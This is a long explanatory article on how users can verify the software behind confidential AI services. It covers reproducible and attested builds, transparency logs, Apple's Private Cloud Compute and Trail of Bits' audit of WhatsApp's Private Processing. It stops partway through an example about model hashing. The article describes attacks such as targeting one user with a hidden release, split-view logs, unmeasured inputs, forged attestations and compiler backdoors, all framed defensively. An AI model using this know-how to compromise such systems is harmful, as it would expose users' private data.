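Secret Network is a blockchain whose users run contracts on data that others cannot see. Its SGX program contains a signature made with its developers' private key. According to a participant in the GitHub discussion *Reproducible builds for enclave binaries*, the build would be reproducible with the same key. Moving to a key controlled by several parties would help, but the network would have to re-encrypt its entire stored state. Users of the version discussed can read the source code, but they have to take the developers' word that the network runs it.

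Following the public instructions reproduced Secret Network's newer SEV-SNP version. On TDX, only two of the five measurements matched, and the developers did not reply.

The overall rate is a poor guide to AI services because 95 of the 115 deployments use SGX. An AI service that needs a GPU runs in a confidential virtual machine, and only 18 deployments use those. Four of the 15 SEV-SNP deployments, which run in confidential virtual machines, reproduced without any help. One interviewed developer called reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee" in these machines because they contain far more software than SGX enclaves, but that is too pessimistic. CCF and Secret Network both became easier to check when they moved to newer hardware.

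The sample has other biases. A project that nobody had touched since early 2020 could count as active, which probably lowers the success rate. But most entries come from a list of open-source projects, and companies with closed source would do worse. The test was also easier than Omar's task, because the researchers compared their builds with published reference values and released programs. Omar has to match a report from a live server, and that report may include the cloud host's closed firmware.

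The causes of failure should carry over better than the failure rate. For example, a compiler that records folder names does so whether the compiled program runs in an enclave or in a virtual machine.

### Why developers leave it undone

Most of these failures look avoidable if a folder name is sometimes all that is missing. To find out why developers don't avoid them, Wilde and colleagues invited 62 contributors to SGX projects to an interview, and 12 took part. Only one said reproducibility was a priority, while eight said it had little or no priority.

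This is partly because the word "reproducible" confused participants. Seven took it in the scientific sense, to mean that other people could repeat a published result, and only three described getting the same binary from the same source. The most common practical complaint, from six participants, was that they did not control the whole build. In a large company, another team often runs the build servers, and a single library from elsewhere can change the hash.

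Making builds reproducible seems to take a manageable amount of work. One team assigned an employee to it full time, who finished in five or six weeks. The developer who did make reproducibility a priority estimated that it took 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years. One participant raised a separate concern about security fixes. Outsiders can rebuild the fixed version only if the company publishes its source, but attackers can then read the fix and exploit servers that haven't installed it yet.

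Customers give developers little incentive to make builds reproducible. The same developer sells reproducibility as a feature and finds that customers think it important until they learn what checking involves, then settle for a checkbox. Another said that companies know about the problem and "don't want to invest manpower". Twelve volunteers, half of them academics, can't show how common these attitudes are, but their accounts fit the technical results, in which most projects lacked documentation or a reference value and few faced a problem that engineers don't know how to solve.

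### Building inside a TEE

An *attested build* avoids the need for identical output. The build runs once, inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement of what went in and what came out. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, developed a design that treats both the machine's owner and the program under construction as possibly hostile. For Ruth's chatbot, it would work as follows:

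1. A server starts a fresh TEE from a public builder image. The image contains the compilers and a small supervising program.
2. The supervisor opens a sandbox within the TEE, where the build will run.
3. The sandbox downloads the chatbot's source code and build instructions and passes their hash, a3f0, to the supervisor. No code from the chatbot project has run yet, and the supervisor accepts this value only once.
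4. The build runs. The supervisor no longer trusts anything in the sandbox, because build instructions can execute any code their writer likes.
5. The sandbox hands over the hash of the finished program, 5c1e.
6. The supervisor asks the hardware for an attestation report that covers the builder image, a3f0 and 5c1e.
7. The company publishes the report with the program and enters it in a public log. The server destroys the TEE.

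Anyone who trusts the hardware and the builder image can accept that source a3f0 produced program 5c1e, even if different timestamps or folder names would give a second build a different hash. The technique would also make it harder to repeat the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders inserted malicious code on the company's build server and left the source code clean.

The prototype worked on five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. It also built the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler, with no changes to their source. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds, and builds took 14% longer, or 62% longer with a stronger sandbox. Hugenroth and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated tool and found no way to alter the code or the result undetected, assuming the TEE is sound. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro system, so that assumption requires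 trusting Amazon, which supplies the hypervisor and signs the reports.

Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, present a system that relies on AMD or Intel for the signature. Kettle writes a document listing the source version, every dependency, the compilers and the hash of the finished program, and puts the document's own hash in the attestation report's field for user data. A recipient makes three checks:

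- AMD or Intel certified the key that signed the report, and the measurement in it belongs to a known Kettle release.
- The document's hash matches the one in the report.
- The program's hash matches the one in the document.

Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as future work. Hugenroth and colleagues consider one a requirement, and they have the better case. A hostile build script that shares a virtual machine with the recording software might tamper with the record, and the hardware would then sign the false version.

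In both systems, Omar now has the same question about the builder. Its image also has a measurement, say 77b2, which is as opaque as 5c1e was. If only the builder's developers can say what 77b2 stands for, Omar has to trust them instead of the chatbot company. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend that the first builder image come from a reproducible build. Kettle already does this, so anyone can rebuild its image from public source and compare the measurement.

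The compiler that built the builder could be malicious as well. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into a chosen program and also into any new copy of itself, so that the back door doesn't appear in the source code of either. The defence is to start from machine code small enough for a person to inspect, then build every later tool from source. Kettle uses StageX, a set of tools that takes this approach. The company Turnkey also builds its enclaves with StageX.

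Tracing trust back through the software can therefore end in something people can read, while tracing it back through the hardware ends in a signature they have to accept. Arko and Asad claim assurance comparable to that of a reproducible build, but a reproducible build gives stronger assurance because Omar can repeat it on any computer without relying on any one chip maker's certificate.

If Ruth already accepts AMD's signature as proof of what the chatbot's server is running, a builder on AMD hardware adds no new company that she has to trust. But it makes a single forgery more valuable to an attacker, because one false build report could make a malicious program look legitimate to every user of every server that runs it. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build on several makers' hardware and comparing the results, so that a user needs only one of the makers to be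 honest.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust the chip maker in this step. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores proofs that a specific compiler produced a specific binary from specific source code, which others can check without repeating the compilation. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for now, because the computing power needed to produce them grows with the size of the computation, and compiling a large program takes a lot of computation.

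### When the source is secret

Many companies will not publish their source code, and a reproducible build then doesn't help Omar. An attested build can still help if a hired reviewer reads the source with hash a3f0 and signs a finding, because the build report ties that finding to the program with measurement 5c1e. Omar still has to trust the reviewer. Kettle also lets a company keep its code from the build machine's owner by sending it over the same kind of attested connection that carries Ruth's question.

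Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, presented in October 2026, replaces the reviewer with software. An auditing program runs inside a TEE, examines the secret source and produces a verdict, and the hardware signs the verdict together with the source's hash. The aim is to certify a property of the program, such as the absence of any path by which confidential input could reach an untrusted output. For Ruth's chatbot, the verifier would link three signed reports:

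| Signed report | What it connects |
|---|---|
| From the builder, once per release | Source a3f0 and build settings e419, with program 5c1e |
| From the auditor, once per release | Source a3f0 and build settings e419, with the audit's public settings and its verdict |
| From the live server, at each check | The running program, with measurement 5c1e |

The hashes a3f0 and e419 appear in both of the first two reports, so the auditor examined the same code that the builder compiled. The hash 5c1e appears in the first and third, so the server is running the program the builder produced. The company cannot substitute an audit of a cleaner program, because its hash would differ. The verifier sees the hashes, audit settings and verdict, but never the source or the finished program.

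The chatbot's code can stay secret, but the builder and auditor that certify it must be open to inspection, either as published binaries or through reproducible builds. Otherwise, as Imamura says, trust would shift to whoever supplied the reference values for those tools.

The method can also apply to things other than code. Imamura suggests certifying an AI model's secret weights (the numbers it learned in training) with a score on a test of resistance to malicious prompts. An open-source server would then report the hash of the weights it loaded.

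Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a scanner that looks for security problems in Python code, on a script inside an SGX enclave. A clean result would not show that the chatbot keeps Ruth's blood test private, because a few lines that send text to an advertiser can look like any other network request. Tracing where the text goes would be much more informative. Since the audit settings are public, a dishonest company can also run the same tool beforehand and rewrite its code until it passes.

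The company chooses which certificates to show, so it could run 20 audits, fail 19 and present only the one it passed. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that verifiers decide in advance which audits they require. That works for a large customer or a regulator with some bargaining power, but Omar would have to take what the company offers.

Verifiers must still trust the chip maker and trust the build and audit tools to work correctly. They also need some confidence in whoever holds the machine, since researchers have extracted signing keys from current processors with cheap equipment. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host the builder and the auditor. The prototype so far only produces an audit certificate. The attested build and the verifier that would link the reports are still designs.

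### Who will do the rebuilding

Ruth will not compile a chatbot's source code before asking the chatbot about a blood test. Two of the developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed thought reproducibility was irrelevant to end users for this reason, and one said that most people will want to trust some service or public statement. A reproducible build may seem to achieve little if nearly everyone relies on someone else's word anyway.

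The usual reply is that one honest rebuilder is enough. A company that ships a program different from its published source can't know in advance who will compile the source and compare the two. A rebuilder who finds a mismatch can publish the build instructions, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it, so Ruth doesn't have to decide whether Omar is trustworthy. An audit firm's certificate doesn't offer this protection, because outsiders can't repeat the audit.

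The reply holds only where builds normally match, because a mismatch is not a useful warning when most projects produce one for innocent reasons. Wilde and colleagues were honest rebuilders, and they published mismatches for 11 deployments whose developers never answered. Any of these mismatches could hide a back door, or could just as easily come from a folder name, as CCF's did. The researchers looked closely at two of the 11, ruled out several causes in each and still couldn't explain the difference.

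Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has a public service, reproduce.debian.net, that rebuilds its packages and compares the results. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that in May 2026 the service had reproduced more than 98% of the packages planned for the next release. A package that fails is therefore easy to notice. According to heise online's *Debian 14*, the project now keeps such packages out of the version it is preparing for release. Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image.

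Someone also has to rebuild every release. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that reproducible builds improve security only when independent parties keep rebuilding, and the possibility of a check offers little protection if the company can see that nobody is checking. TEE projects can reuse some of Debian's rebuilding work. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes system images made largely from Debian packages. Flashbots archives the signed results of Debian's rebuilds, so users can check those without recompiling every package. Independent parties still need to rebuild the parts that a company writes itself, and Wilde and colleagues know of no systematic attempt to rebuild TEE software before their own.

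Attested builds reduce the work for volunteers, who could rebuild one builder image per release and publish its measurement. That image could then compile thousands of programs. Ruth's app could check the build report automatically, since this takes one signature check and a few hash comparisons. For users who accept the chip maker's signature, attested builds are probably the more realistic way to cover software that nobody would volunteer to rebuild.

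A rebuild can also come too late. If Omar finds the mismatch a week after a release, Ruth may already have sent her blood test results. The threat of discovery should deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it will do less to stop an intruder who needs only a day or an operator acting under a government order.

Rebuilders can only test the releases they know about, so a program compiled for Ruth alone would escape them.

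## Public logs of released software

Suppose Omar rebuilds the chatbot, gets 5c1e and finds nothing wrong in the code. The company updates the chatbot every week, so Ruth's app accepts any program the company has signed. The company can compile a second program, with measurement c803, that copies every question to someone else. It signs c803 as a security update and routes only Ruth's connection to a server running it. The processor correctly attests c803, and Ruth gets the same answers as before. Omar's requests still go to servers running 5c1e, so he has no reason to suspect anything. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe this attack on a confidential AI service and suggest that a local authority might force a company to carry it out.

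The standard defence is a transparency log, a public list of releases that the company can add to but can't rewrite. Ruth's app refuses any program that isn't on the list, so the company has to list c803, where Omar can see it, before using it on her. Browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposed one for Debian's packages, partly so that an attacker couldn't send a back door to selected users without being noticed.

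### How a log proves what it contains

An ordinary list on the company's website would not be enough, because the company could delete c803 after the attack. A transparency log makes deletions detectable by arranging its entries as the leaves of a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Take a log with four releases whose entries have the hashes A, B, C and D, where C belongs to the chatbot release 5c1e. The log's operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

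AB = hash( A ‖ B )

CD = hash( C ‖ D )

root = hash( AB ‖ CD )

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed snapshot is a *checkpoint*. Changing any entry would change the root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a release is in the log. Ruth's app receives the checkpoint and the two hashes D and AB. It computes C from the release, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed root. The app does not need the other releases. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. Software engineer Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* compares such a proof to a "fat signature", because a server can send it with the data and the app can verify it without contacting the log.

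A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the company publishes two more releases, E and F, and hashes them into EF. The new root is hash( old root ‖ EF ). Omar, who kept the old checkpoint, asks for EF, calculates this hash and compares it with the new root. If the company had removed or altered an earlier release, it could not feasibly find a value for EF that produces the new root. Proofs for logs of other sizes work the same way but need a few more hashes.

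These proofs don't show whether a release does what its publisher claims, and Valsorda calls logs useless without monitoring. For the programming language Go, Google logs the hash of every version of every public package it sees, Go's download tool checks the inclusion proof each time, and separate services watch the log for new entries. For Ruth's chatbot, somebody has to notice the log entry c803 and find out what it is.

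Web browsers trust log operators in a way that an AI app should not. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no major browser that checks inclusion proofs itself. Browsers accept a signed promise from the log's operator to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours. A dishonest operator can sign the promise and never add the certificate, so in Treitz's formal analysis the basic system identifies wrongdoers only if the log's operator is honest. Google reduces the risk by collecting promises from some Chrome users and checking them later. Browsers have a privacy reason not to check proofs themselves, since asking a log about a website's certificate reveals who is visiting the site. That reason hardly applies to a chatbot whose users all connect to the same few releases.

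### Two versions of one log

The company can also cheat by showing Ruth and Omar different logs, which is called a *split view*. The logs are identical up to last week, but only Ruth's contains c803. Ruth's inclusion proof works, and so do both sets of consistency proofs, because each person compares the log only with what the company showed them before.

A split view is hard to sustain. The two trees have different roots and can never be merged, so the company has to keep Ruth on her own branch for as long as she uses the app. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft on logs for messaging keys from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes such a fork as permanent and easily detectable, but it is easy to detect only if someone compares Ruth's checkpoint with Omar's. According to *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), existing designs all depend on something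 outside the log for this comparison, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain or a channel where participants share what they have seen.

Many newer logs use witnesses, an idea that goes back to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015). A witness is an independent server that stores the last checkpoint it signed. It adds its signature to a new checkpoint from the company only if it receives a correct consistency proof. An honest witness that has signed Omar's branch will not sign Ruth's. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, allows an app to require several of them before it accepts an inclusion proof.

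How many signatures the app should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If *d* of 15 witnesses are dishonest, the company can collect at most 15 + *d* signatures across the two branches, because an honest witness signs one branch and a dishonest one signs both. If the app requires 8 signatures, the company needs 16 in total, so one dishonest witness is enough. If it requires 10, the company needs 20 and has to corrupt five witnesses. Ruth's app and Omar must also use the same list of witnesses, because otherwise the company could show one branch to her witnesses and the other to his. Witnesses can also include the time in their signatures, which stops the company from hiding c803 by giving Omar an old checkpoint.

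Witnesses don't examine the releases, so they would sign a log containing c803 as long as everyone could see it. They also have to be independent of one another, and so far few are. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. In 2026 that team was still preparing its production service.

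Kucherenko and colleagues instead propose that each user's device sign the log root it sees and pass it on to the user's contacts. A user who gets a new phone has to meet a contact in person to restore the link. Their proof assumes that every user is online in every round, so they don't consider the design ready for use.

### Catching a bad release afterwards

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a Code Transparency Service, a log that accepts signed claims from everyone who contributes to a confidential service. The chatbot company registers its program, the cloud host its container software, and the chip maker its firmware. A security expert might also register a review. Before adding a claim, the log applies rules, which might require that a release come from the main branch of a public project, that an attested build produced the program, or that copies of secret source code be stored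 where the company can't delete them.

A claim that passes goes into the log, and the service returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof and a signed root. Ruth's app then requires three matching items: the processor's attestation report, the company's claim for the same measurement, and the receipt. A receipt can also prove that no newer claim has replaced this one. If the host fetches a new receipt every day, it can't quietly run last year's version with a known vulnerability.

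The service runs inside a TEE too. Its prototype uses the SGX version of Microsoft's CCF, the framework that outsiders could rebuild only after learning a folder's name. A compromised TEE could issue false receipts, but each receipt is signed, so an auditor with the receipt and a copy of the log can show that the two don't match.

The service does not require anyone to review a program before its release. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues think such a requirement would be too demanding, because experts can miss serious flaws for years, cloud services often change weekly, and urgent security fixes must be released before every user has had time to read them. They argue that a permanent, signed record of each release deters misconduct well enough, since an auditor can later find a bad release and prove who signed it.

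This reasoning has worked fairly well for website certificates. Logs exposed improper certificates issued by Symantec, and browsers can stop accepting certificates from an issuer that breaks the rules. The affected websites can then get new ones. But Ruth can't replace her medical history once it has leaked, so a log, like a rebuild, can expose c803 too late to help her.

The log protects data like hers only by deterring the attack. Like the threat of a rebuild, it works best against a company with a reputation to protect. It doesn't deter an intruder who has stolen the company's signing key, because the record points to the company. A government that can order the release may also be able to order silence about it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that later audits "detect and deter (but not prevent)" the more sophisticated attacks.

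Their design allows stricter rules. Ruth's app could send recipe questions immediately but hold back health questions until a release has been public for a week, or until a reviewer she trusts has registered a favourable claim. The same delay would apply to a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Accountability after the fact can reasonably replace prior review when the provider has a reputation to lose and a leak would do limited harm, but for medical records or a journalist's sources it can only supplement prior review.

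### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple put a log at the centre of Private Cloud Compute, which it launched in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for a phone. The servers, or nodes, originally all used Apple's own chips. (Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres.) As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes it, a request proceeds as follows:

1. The user's phone receives the attestations and public keys of a small group of nodes.
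2. It checks that Apple has certified each node and that the measurements of the node's software match a release in the public log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it.
4. A node computes the answer, returns it and deletes the data.

Apple also removed the usual ways for staff to look inside a server. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they run only code that Apple signed and the chip loaded at start-up. They encrypt their storage with random keys that they discard at each restart.

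Apple gives researchers an unusual amount of material. It publishes the finished software of every production release, including start-up firmware that it normally encrypts. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a test environment that boots this software in a virtual machine on an ordinary recent Mac, where anyone can send it requests, modify it and debug it. Apple has also released the source code of a few important components, such as the one that checks attestations and the one that filters what a node may record. It offers researchers up to $1 million for finding a serious flaw.

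The table separates the checks open to Omar from the parts he has to take on Apple's word.

| Part of the system | What an outsider can do | What rests on Apple |
|---|---|---|
| List of releases | Inspect it and verify that Apple only adds to it | Running the log and showing everyone the same one |
| Server software | Download, study and run the binaries | Publishing them promptly |
| Source code | Read selected components under a limited licence | Everything unpublished, and the match between source and binary |
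| The phone's check of the server | Take the phone's software apart | Writing that software and updating it |
| Identity of each server | Little | Deciding which machines get a certificate |
| The chip | Look for flaws from outside | Its design and the secrecy of its keys |

The 90-day rule weakens the second row. Apple promises to publish a release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A node can therefore handle requests for up to three months while Omar can see only the release's hash. The log commits Apple to a specific program, but nobody outside Apple can examine that program until Apple publishes it.

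*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* rates Apple's service as the furthest along of its kind but says Apple's builds aren't reproducible, so Omar also has to study the binaries themselves. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned at launch that an entirely custom and proprietary system would make outside audits much more complex. The test environment is useful, but it imitates the chip's security processor in software, so it can't reveal a fault in the real one.

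AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2025), based on a talk by the engineer Jonathan Mortensen, identifies the origin of the servers' keys as the point on which users must still trust Apple. If Apple certified a key that also existed outside the chip, every check on Ruth's phone would still succeed, but anyone holding the other copy could read her requests. Apple says several of its teams cross-check each server on arrival. The accounting firm EY examined this process for Apple, and EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) found the controls effective over the year to April 2026. The examination did not cover users' devices or the physical security that three outside companies provide at some of the data centres.

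In the chatbot example, the chip maker, the service provider and the cloud host were separate companies. Apple fills all three roles and also makes the phone that checks the nodes. It could in principle change the phone's software to accept unlisted nodes, or read the question before the phone encrypts it. So attestation here doesn't move trust from an operator to a chip maker, because they are the same company.

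Private Cloud Compute still restricts what Apple can do unnoticed. iPhone owners already trust Apple not to spy on them through their phones, and the system aims to require as little additional trust as possible. A curious employee can't log in to a server and read requests, and a court can't obtain prompts that have been deleted. To cheat, Apple would have to log a malicious release, misuse its certificates or alter the phone. Researchers can take apart a phone they own, which they can't do with a server in Apple's building.

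### Making it hard to single out one user

A log ensures that c803 is public, but the company could still publish it and run it on one server that only Ruth uses. *Non-targetability* means that an operator cannot single out one user for different software or a compromised machine. Apple made it a core requirement, and its definition covers attackers who can open a server in the data centre or tamper with it in the supply chain. These attackers should have to attempt a broad compromise of the system to reach any particular person.

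The method prevents anyone who directs traffic from knowing whose request it is. An outside company relays each request, so Apple's equipment receives the relay's network address instead of Ruth's. The unencrypted part of the request contains only what the system needs to pick a suitable model. Her phone shows that she is entitled to use the service by attaching a token made with a *blind signature*, which means the issuer signs the token without seeing its contents and can't recognise it later. Mortensen compares this to an arcade, where a customer buys coins at the counter and the machines accept any coin without identifying who bought it.

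Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests, then offers the phone a small group of nodes. It can't identify the user, so it can't steer Ruth towards a bad node. Apple adds that outsiders can test the load balancer's selections statistically for bias.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 nodes and the phone encrypts each request for 10 of them chosen at random. An attacker who controls one node can decrypt about one request in 1,000, but can't choose whose. To decrypt half of Ruth's requests, the attacker would need to control about 670 nodes, which is far harder to hide.

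This helps even if nobody has fully audited the code. Omar might miss a back door in a large binary, and he can't inspect the chips at all. But if an attacker can't target Ruth alone, using the back door on her means deploying it widely, and each additional machine and victim is another chance of discovery. The Code Transparency Service relies on the threat of exposure, which also becomes more credible because a company can't limit its risk by attacking one person for one afternoon.

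The protection weakens as a person makes more requests. With the same numbers, someone who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance that the attacker's single node can decrypt at least one. People can easily make many requests without realizing it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for a summary of an email sends the email to Apple's servers, and that the phone doesn't tell the user when it has used them. The text of a request may also identify its author, as Ruth's would if her name were on the blood test.

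Non-targetability also depends on the relay. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple's relay operators, Cloudflare and Fastly, could collude with Apple to identify a user's requests and send them to a compromised node. In a subtler attack, Ruth would be given her own encryption key, which would mark every request she makes. Apple counters this by publishing the keys in its log, where a key made for one user would be noticeable. Non-targetability offers no protection against a malicious release that Apple installs on every node.

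### What outsiders have found since

Dittmar and colleagues examined the user's side of the system between mid-2025 and early 2026. They took apart the relevant programs on a Mac with its protections switched off, then confirmed that a research iPhone used the same implementation. They found that the devices follow Apple's published protocol, including the check of each node's attestation. This is good evidence that the check takes place, which Ruth would otherwise have to assume.

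The researchers also altered the tokens that authorise requests and watched how the servers reacted. Each device holds a long-lived token, which it uses to obtain many one-time tokens. Several results conflicted with what Apple had published or implied:

- Each one-time token comes with an extra value, a salt, that ties it to the long-lived token. Anyone holding all three can tell which requests belong together.
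- Tokens from two different Macs worked in combination, although Apple's documentation said that the server checked whether they belonged together.
- The same one-time token worked between two and five times.
- A server accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out. The published source code contains a check for this, but it appeared to be switched off.

None of this exposed anyone's questions. The last three faults mainly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service. The salt affects privacy, but Apple limits the danger by giving all three values only to the node that handles the request, which can read the question anyway. However, non-targetability is meant to limit the harm from a compromised node, and an attacker who could group requests could more easily work out who sent them.

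The missing signature check matters most for public auditability. Omar could have read Apple's source code, found the check and wrongly concluded that the servers perform it. Dittmar and colleagues learned that the servers skip it only by sending a bad token. Most privacy promises can't be tested this way. The researchers confirmed that earlier requests did not affect the model's answers, which is consistent with the servers keeping nothing, but a server that secretly saved a copy of each request would give the same answers.

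They reported the faults to Apple before publication. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

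## Commissioned audits compared with public checking

Dittmar and colleagues could test Apple's servers only by sending them requests and watching what came back. A security firm that the company hires can read the source code, log in to the servers and question the engineers. It can find out, for example, whether a server performs a check that its design calls for. But the company decides what the firm sees and for how long, and people who read the firm's report can't repeat the work.

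Private Processing, the confidential computing service that WhatsApp's AI features rely on, is an unusually well-documented case. When WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2025), announced the service in April 2025, it promised that independent researchers would be able to verify it continuously. Two security firms that Meta had hired were already reviewing it, and their reports came out that August.

### From a group chat to Meta's servers

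Suppose Ruth has told a WhatsApp group about her blood test, and Lena, another member, asks for a summary of her unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages all the way from one phone to another, so Meta's servers normally can't read them. To write a summary, however, a model on those servers needs the text. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the steps:

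1. Lena's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by Fastly, a company that delivers web content. Fastly removes the phone's network address before passing the request on.
3. Meta's load balancer picks a server without knowing who is asking. A confidential virtual machine there, on an AMD processor, returns an attestation report that includes a random number from Lena's phone.
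4. The phone checks the report against AMD's root certificate. It also checks that the internet company Cloudflare has signed the measurement as an entry in a log.
5. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the messages so that only this virtual machine can read them. The machine passes them over a similar attested connection to another one with an Nvidia GPU, where the model writes the summary.

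Fastly's job is to provide non-targetability. It also hands out the encryption keys that phones use to reach Meta, so that Meta can't identify Lena by giving her a unique key. The arrangement fails if the two companies collude, and it relies on a contract between them to prevent that.

Cloudflare's job is to keep the list of releases. It gives each entry a number, a date and a signature, and anyone can download the entries. But the log has no hash tree. Meta's own description is "a simple log maintained by a third party", so Omar can't ask for a consistency proof. When Trail of Bits reviewed the system in early 2025, its consultants pointed out that Meta and Cloudflare could together replace an old entry. Omar could detect this only by comparing every entry with someone who had kept a copy. They suggested linking the entries:

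digest(new) = hash( digest(old) ‖ new entry )

AMD's security processor uses the same construction for pages of memory. Two people who agree on the latest digest also agree on the whole history. Meta replied that cheating already required two companies, and that future versions would allow a cryptographic check. About 20 months after the review, the white paper still describes the simple log.

Lena does have some evidence of her own. The app can show her a transparency report containing the attestation report that her phone accepted, Cloudflare's signature and the entry's number. If she sends these to Omar, he can look for the same entry in his copy of the log. (She should first remove the summary and the name of the conversation, which are in the report too.)

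### What Trail of Bits found

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants reviewed the system from 3 to 28 February 2025, spending 12 engineer-weeks in total. They had the source code, internal documents and access to running machines, and they assumed that the attacker might be a Meta engineer. They checked Meta's fixes in April and May and confirmed one more fix in August. The final report is dated 26 August 2025.

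They found 28 issues and rated eight of them high in severity. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight open. These are the eight serious ones:

| Problem in February 2025 | What a dishonest insider could have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement left out a file of settings | Run extra code in a machine that still passed attestation | Fixed |
| The measurement left out the host's description of the hardware | Read or change protected memory during start-up | Fixed |
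| The app believed the firmware's own statement of its version | Pass off old, breakable firmware as current | Fixed |
| Attestation reports contained no random number from the phone | Reuse a stolen report and key indefinitely | Fixed |
| Nothing checked the GPU's attestation | Substitute a device that copied the data | Fixed |
| The app did not check which log an entry came from | Run a release listed only in an unwatched test log | Fixed |
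| The app accepted any genuine AMD processor | Use a key extracted from a chip elsewhere | Partly fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the server images | Hide a back door in a published image | Partly fixed |

The first two problems involve *unmeasured inputs*, data that the protected machine uses but the measurement doesn't cover. In Ruth's chatbot example, the digest 5c1e covers what the host loads at launch. If the program then reads its settings from a disk that the host supplies, the host can change those settings without changing the digest.

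Some settings can make a program load extra code, so anyone who controlled the settings file could have taken over WhatsApp's protected machine. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and restricts the characters they may contain.

The hardware description had a similar weakness. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that list its devices, and these tables can contain short programs for the operating system to run. The consultants supplied their own table and used it to write to the machine's memory. Meta fixed this by including a hash of the expected tables in the measurement and having the start-up software check the host's tables against that hash.

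Unmeasured inputs can defeat every form of public checking described so far. An insider could still read the messages even if Omar rebuilt the program, read the code, found the program's measurement in the log and received a fresh report with a valid signature. Omar would catch the problem only if he noticed, while reading the code, that the program trusts an unmeasured input from the host. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a summary for other developers, Trail of Bits recommends measuring every input or treating it as hostile, and expects other systems to have the same kinds of flaw.

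The next two problems were in the phone's checks. WhatsApp's app read the firmware's version from the attestation report without comparing it with the version in AMD's certificate for the signing key. The firmware writes the version in the report, so compromised firmware can report a false one, but it can't alter the certificate.

The app also didn't require the server to include a fresh random number, like the 48213 in Ruth's example. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once, even a machine bought for the purpose, could therefore have copied its key and report and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely from an ordinary server.

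The GPU problem shows the value of giving auditors access to a system's internals. According to the design documents that Meta gave the consultants, the system verified the GPUs' attestations, but the consultants found that the software neither requested nor checked any. Lena's phone never communicates directly with the GPU, so nobody could have discovered this by experimenting with the app, the way Dittmar and colleagues discovered Apple's missing signature check.

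Outsiders could probably have found several of the other flaws. Anyone can reverse-engineer the WhatsApp app, and four of the eight problems were in what the app did or didn't check. The unmeasured inputs were harder to find without a copy of the server's software. The hired consultants' main advantage was that they found the flaws before people started sending messages to the service.

### Two serious problems that remain in part

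Trail of Bits' summary states that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. But the full report marks two high-severity problems as only partly resolved, and both concern what outsiders can verify.

The app did not check whether the AMD processor belonged to Meta. Researchers have published keys extracted from AMD chips, and an insider could have used one to sign a false report. Meta now logs a hash of the certificate of each processor it uses. An outsider can search the list for chips they know are compromised, but can't confirm that the others are in Meta's buildings or that nobody has tampered with them.

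The other is reproducibility. Hess and colleagues judged the system by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which a release may contain malicious code as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. They thought the system they first saw failed even this test. An engineer had compiled the start-up firmware by hand, and the build process fetched the result from internal storage. One person could have altered a few instructions in the firmware with little chance that anyone, including Meta's own security staff, would ever notice.

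Meta now builds the images automatically from recorded source code and keeps lists of the outside components in them. This makes it much harder for one engineer to deceive Meta, but outsiders still can't rebuild a whole image and compare it with Meta's. Lilly's matching builds of the standard Linux kernel are a step toward making that possible.

The eight issues that Meta left open are all of low or informational severity. Two of them say something about what a log entry is worth. WhatsApp's log includes hashes of AI models as well as programs, and Meta computed a model's hash from the contents of its files in alphabetical order, leaving out the file names. Suppose a reviewer approves a folder with two files:

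- *a-notes*, with contents X, which nothing uses
- *model*, with contents Y

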